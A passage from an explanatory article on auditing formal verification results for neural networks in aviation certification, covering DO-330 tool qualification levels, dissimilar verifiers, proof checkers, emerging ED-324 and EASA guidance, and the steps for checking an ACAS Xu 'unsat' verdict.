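The region is also very small. By the team's measurements, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest prompt with one token replaced. The certificate therefore covers no real prompt except the original. The method's running time also grows quickly. Checking one layer's attention in a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 took about 45 minutes per prompt, even though the prompts were only eight tokens long.

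Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. Current models also accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Faster verifiers may handle larger models, but a proof that the next token stays the same would still not show whether the model's answer is safe.

Other researchers are trying different kinds of property. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes matching types of transformer to simpler, well-understood models of computation, so that mathematicians can prove what each type can and can't do. BEAVER, a tool described in *Veriphi* (2026), systematically explores the texts a language model could generate and checks them against a rule. Once the model breaks the rule, no later text can be able to repair it, so a ban on a particular command would qualify. An engineer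 could use such a proof where a language model sends commands to a machine, because an ordinary safety analysis of the machine can supply the list of forbidden commands.

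## How a verification result is audited

An engineer who uses an "unsat" result in a safety argument eventually has to convince someone who did not run the verifier. In aviation, that person usually represents a certification authority, whose rules about software tools predate neural network verification.

### What aviation rules ask of a verification tool

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. Two companion documents appeared with it in December 2011: DO-330, on software tools, and DO-333, on formal methods, which are techniques based on mathematical proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises all three in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). They aren't mandatory, but an applicant who uses another method has to show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety. The American counterpart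 is the FAA's *AC 20-115D*.

"Tool qualification" is the process of obtaining credit for a tool's results in a particular certification project. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standards require and nobody verifies the tool's output. An "unsat" result without a certificate fits this description well.

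The amount of work required to qualify a tool depends on how much harm the airborne software could do and how the applicant uses the tool. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) describes the tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool produces part of the airborne software | Tool checks the software and also replaces other work | Tool only checks the software |
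|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verifier can miss an error in a network but can't insert one, so it belongs in one of the last two columns. The verifier needs TQL-5 if the applicant uses the proof only to show that the property holds, and TQL-4 at levels A and B if the applicant also uses the proof to justify skipping some tests.

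TQL-5 has 14 objectives, compared with 76 for TQL-1. At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool is supposed to do and runs tests to show that it does so, but doesn't need evidence of how the developers built it. From TQL-4 upwards, according to Cofer, the tool has to meet essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself.

DO-333 adds a soundness requirement, but Cofer points out that it applies to the underlying method, not the program. The typical evidence of soundness is peer-reviewed papers. The requirement would rule out SobolBox, which only samples a network's outputs. It would not have ruled out α,β-CROWN while its bounds library mishandled average pooling, because the error was in the program and the published method was sound. Black-box tests could also have missed the error if they used only the default stride.

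Cofer, who then worked at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, thought formal methods researchers believed the requirements for qualifying a tool were stricter than they were. He did not want to make them stricter because he feared this would discourage companies from using the tools. The worry is reasonable, since a proof from an imperfect verifier still covers inputs that no test would reach. But an applicant can make the TQL-5 tests much more demanding with little extra effort by including decoy networks with planted counterexamples.

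### Whether a second verifier earns credit

DO-330 lists "dissimilar tools" as an example of an alternative method of qualification, but the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) rejects the reading that two unqualified verifiers could therefore replace a qualified one. Using two tools may change whether each needs qualification and at what level, but the applicant still has to meet the objectives for whatever level results. The paper doesn't specify how far the level can fall, and it isn't official policy because the forum is a user group.

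In *Dissimilar tools*, a personal view, the certification consultant Pothon (2015) argues that unqualified tools earn no credit, however many are used. At software levels A and B, though, an applicant could propose two dissimilar verifiers at a lower tool qualification level, TQL-5, instead of one at TQL-4. This would help when the developer can't supply the records that TQL-4 demands, and academic teams probably seldom keep such records even if they publish all their code. Pothon still considers the benefits of dissimilar tools generally very low.

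Aircraft designers can sometimes use two independent components developed to level B where a single one would need level A. Pothon argues against applying this rule to tools, because both components fly on the aircraft and one can contain the other's failure, whereas a tool affects safety only through errors that it leaves in the software. In practice, authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified tools for simple jobs such as comparing two files, but a neural network verifier is much more complicated.

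The applicant must also show that the tools are dissimilar. In Pothon's account, they can't share code such as libraries, and even a shared programming language may be a problem because both tools would depend on the same compiler or interpreter. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would fail because both use auto_LiRPA. The dissimilarity of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT would be open to question because both run in Python, while the argument would be stronger for α,β-CROWN and CORA, which runs in MATLAB. Pothon advises applicants to put the argument in their certification plan and submit it early, since no official guidance settles the matter.

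### Whether a proof checker earns credit

A neural network verifier can remain unqualified if a qualified proof checker accepts the certificate it produces. A tool doesn't need to be qualified if its output is verified, and DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one.

Mebsout and Tinelli's *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* presents certificates for Kind 2, a tool that proves properties of conventional control software. It also addresses a problem that Marabou's certificates leave open, that a tool may misread its input file and then produce a valid proof about the wrong problem. Kind 2 translates its input into logic, and so does JKind, a tool that another team wrote in a different programming language. Kind 2 then proves that the two translations behave identically and produces a certificate for that proof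 as well. A misreading can still go undetected if both tools make it. A similar check on ONNX files would cover much of what current certificates for neural networks leave unchecked.

NASA funded a trial of this route between 2014 and 2016. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues describe two case studies, one that produced a full qualification package for Kind 2 and another that showed it was feasible to qualify a proof checker instead. In *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, Bush, Oglesby and colleagues simulated the qualification of two other tool sets. All of this work was done as an exercise, not to get an aircraft approved. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that the exercises were done because formal methods tools had rarely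 gone through qualification.

A checker that only confirms the verifier's output would normally need TQL-5, which doesn't require a proof that the checker is correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote their checker in Imandra and proved it correct there, so it would exceed the standard on that point, but they would still have to write the operational requirements and tests that TQL-5 expects.

### Guidance written for neural networks

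DO-178C calls for developers to trace source code back to requirements, which nobody can do for the individual weights of a network. Industry and regulators have been writing new guidance to fill this gap, but most of it is unfinished.

The main industry standard will be ED-324, which SAE International will publish in the United States as ARP6983. A joint committee has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases due in June 2027. Applicants therefore can't yet claim compliance with a published version.

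EASA's current guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper on "Level 1 and 2" machine learning, meaning systems that assist people or work alongside them. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed turning its approach into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). The consultation was to last three months. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

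Outside aviation, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes a methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. The standard is voluntary and applies to any industry, so following it earns certification credit only if the relevant authority agrees. The most specific advice on dissimilar tools and proof checkers is still the discussion around DO-330, which was written with conventional software in mind.

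The best-documented example of a regulator working with these methods is ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace. The project applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Requirements for such a network include stability, meaning that a small change in the input shouldn't change the estimate much. According to EASA's summary, the project's April 2023 report concluded that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour against key certification objectives. The report recommended no particular tool and found that the tools needed to scale better. Collins Aerospace (2023) went a little further, describing formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for some of those objectives.

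ForMuLA was a demonstration, not an approval, and EASA took part as a research partner. The estimates support maintenance on the ground, where a mistake is easier to correct than in flight. MLEAP, another EASA research project that had started in May 2022, drew on the results, and its test cases included drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu. An auditor therefore has little published precedent for how an authority should examine an "unsat" result before a certified system relies on it.

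### Auditing one "unsat"

Suppose a supplier reports that α,β-CROWN returned "unsat" for the third ACAS Xu property on one of the 45 networks. This property forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and almost dead ahead. A certification authority would mainly review documents, which EASA expects the applicant to make available on request. An auditor can also test the verdict directly. The effort figures below are rough estimates for one small network and an engineer who already knows the tools.

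| Step | Would catch | Would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the files, tool version and settings | Wrong network, outdated specification | A false verdict with perfect records | An hour |
| Check the encoding against the requirement | Wrong units, reversed inequalities | A requirement too weak to keep aircraft apart | Half a day |
| Rerun the verifier | Misreported or unrepeatable verdicts | Bugs that recur on every run | Minutes of computing, up to a day of setup |
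| Attack the property | Counterexamples that are easy to find | Small pockets of counterexamples | One or two hours |
| Run a dissimilar verifier | Coding errors peculiar to the first tool | Shared assumptions, including exact arithmetic | One to three days, plus licences |
| Check a certificate | Errors in the search or its arithmetic | Misreadings made before the proof begins | Half an hour of computing, a day or two of setup |
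| Compare the deployed program | Conversion errors, wrong weights | Differences on inputs that nobody ran | Days to weeks, plus access to the hardware |

The auditor first records a cryptographic hash of the network and specification files, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. With 45 similar networks, someone could easily have verified the wrong one. The tool's name isn't enough to identify the program. The α,β-CROWN team keeps its competition entry in a separate repository and, as Ladner and colleagues note, asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the competition's results. The auditor also needs the configuration file, the versions of PyTorch and any outside optimiser, and the numerical precision, since α,β-CROWN can run in 32 or 64 bits. If the supplier can't provide these details, the original verdict is worth very little and the auditor should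 start again from the files.

To check the encoding, the auditor recalculates each number from the written requirement. For example, the benchmark divides angles by 2π, so 0.06 radians should appear in the file as about 0.00955. The output condition needs particular care because the file describes a counterexample, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its author has to negate the property by hand. Here the counterexample should be an input where the score for "clear of conflict" is at or below each of the other four. If the author reversed the inequalities, an "unsat" result would prove only that this score is never the highest. The network selects the advice with the lowest score, so it could still give the forbidden advice.

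The ACAS Xu file is short enough to read line by line. A robustness specification for a small image can be a couple of thousand lines long, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, and nobody can reliably proofread that. A better method is for a second person to write a script that generates the specification from the requirement, without looking at the first file, and then compare the two files.

Rerunning the verifier with identical settings shows whether the supplier reported the result honestly, but it will normally reproduce any mistake the program made. A second run with different settings can be more informative and requires almost nothing extra. On one of the average-pooling networks, for example, splitting on inputs instead of neurons would have avoided three of α,β-CROWN's nine false proofs. This would have given an auditor reason for suspicion, though a missing verdict on the second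 run doesn't prove the first verdict false.

The attack should use separate software, such as ONNX Runtime with the auditor's own search code, because α,β-CROWN has probably already tried its built-in attacks. Random sampling gives a simple guarantee about the volume of the region that contains counterexamples. If they fill a fraction p of it, the probability that n random points all miss them is

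*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),*

which is about 5% when p = 3/n. If a million points reveal nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that counterexamples fill less than three millionths of the region. A network with 300 neurons can process a million inputs very quickly.

The guarantee still leaves room for a fairly wide pocket of counterexamples. The property has five inputs, so a pocket 7.8% as wide as the region in every direction fills only 0.078⁵ of it, or about three millionths, which is right at that limit. A million random samples would miss a pocket half as wide about 91% of the time. An attack that follows the slope of the scores will often do better at finding counterexamples, but it gives no comparable guarantee when it fails.

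CORA is a good choice of dissimilar verifier because it would probably finish on an ACAS Xu problem. If it returned "sat" with a counterexample that replay confirmed, the supplier's claim would be false and the audit would be over. A timeout would not be evidence for or against the claim.

α,β-CROWN doesn't normally write certificates, so the auditor would have to obtain one from another tool, such as PICID. On ACAS Xu, PICID and its checker together need less than half an hour per proof on average. Mebsout and Tinelli regard checking as practical if it slows the process by no more than a factor of about ten, and PICID is well within that limit. But PICID's results on that problem set suggest that the auditor would fail to get a complete certificate for more than a quarter of the properties that hold. When PICID does succeed on a small ReLU network, it may make the separate run of CORA unnecessary,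 because PICID is itself a very different verifier from α,β-CROWN.

All of these steps concern the ONNX file, usually a translation of the network the developers trained. The program in the aircraft may be another translation. The auditor can extract its weights and compare them with those in the file, then run both on the same inputs, including the corners and centre of the region, and record the largest difference between their scores. If the difference is tiny and the property holds by a much wider margin, rounding is unlikely to matter for a network trained in good faith. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that applicants can also claim credit under DO-333 for formal analysis of the executable code, but complete networks are still difficult for software verifiers to analyse.

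An auditor with only one day should spend it on the files, the encoding and the attack. No later step that starts from the same file will catch an error in the specification, but a careful reader can find one without expensive software.

### Reproducing a competition result

VNN-COMP is a good example of how to make such checks repeatable. The organisers publish the networks, specifications and results. Each team must supply scripts that install its tool and run it on a given network and specification with a set time limit. In 2026 the organisers also published the evaluation platform. Anyone can install it on their own server, where it runs the same steps inside a Docker container, an isolated package that holds a program and the software it depends on.

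An auditor could use the platform to repeat α,β-CROWN's whole ACAS Xu run and compare it with the published results. The time limits in a problem set may total at most six hours, so even a slow tool should finish overnight. Few suppliers of safety-critical networks publish anything comparable, but an authority could reasonably ask them for the same package in confidence: both files, the exact tool version, the scripts and the logs.

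The container reproduces the software but not the hardware it ran on. In the competition, α,β-CROWN ran on a rented computer with an A10G graphics processor and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. It may time out on the same problems on a weaker machine, even if it solved them in the competition, and its rounding may change on a different processor. Some of the tools also depend on MATLAB or Gurobi, whose licences restrict access.

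PyRAT, which finished third, is closed source and requires a licence from its developer, CEA. An auditor with a licence could rerun it and test it as a black box, which is all that TQL-5 requires. But the auditor can't properly treat PyRAT and α,β-CROWN as dissimilar tools unless CEA lets the auditor inspect the code in confidence.

The competition's scores may also overstate how well a tool will perform on a new network. Developers choose their own parameters, and in 2026 they had seen the problem sets before the deadline for submitting tools, so they could tune their settings for each set. A supplier with a new network may use the defaults instead. The choice of settings can affect correctness as well as speed. Tsao and Talbot, for example, got false "unsat" verdicts from α,β-CROWN's default branch and bound with the attacks switched off. The auditor should therefore ask which settings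 produced the supplier's "unsat", and test the verifier with those settings on problems with known answers.
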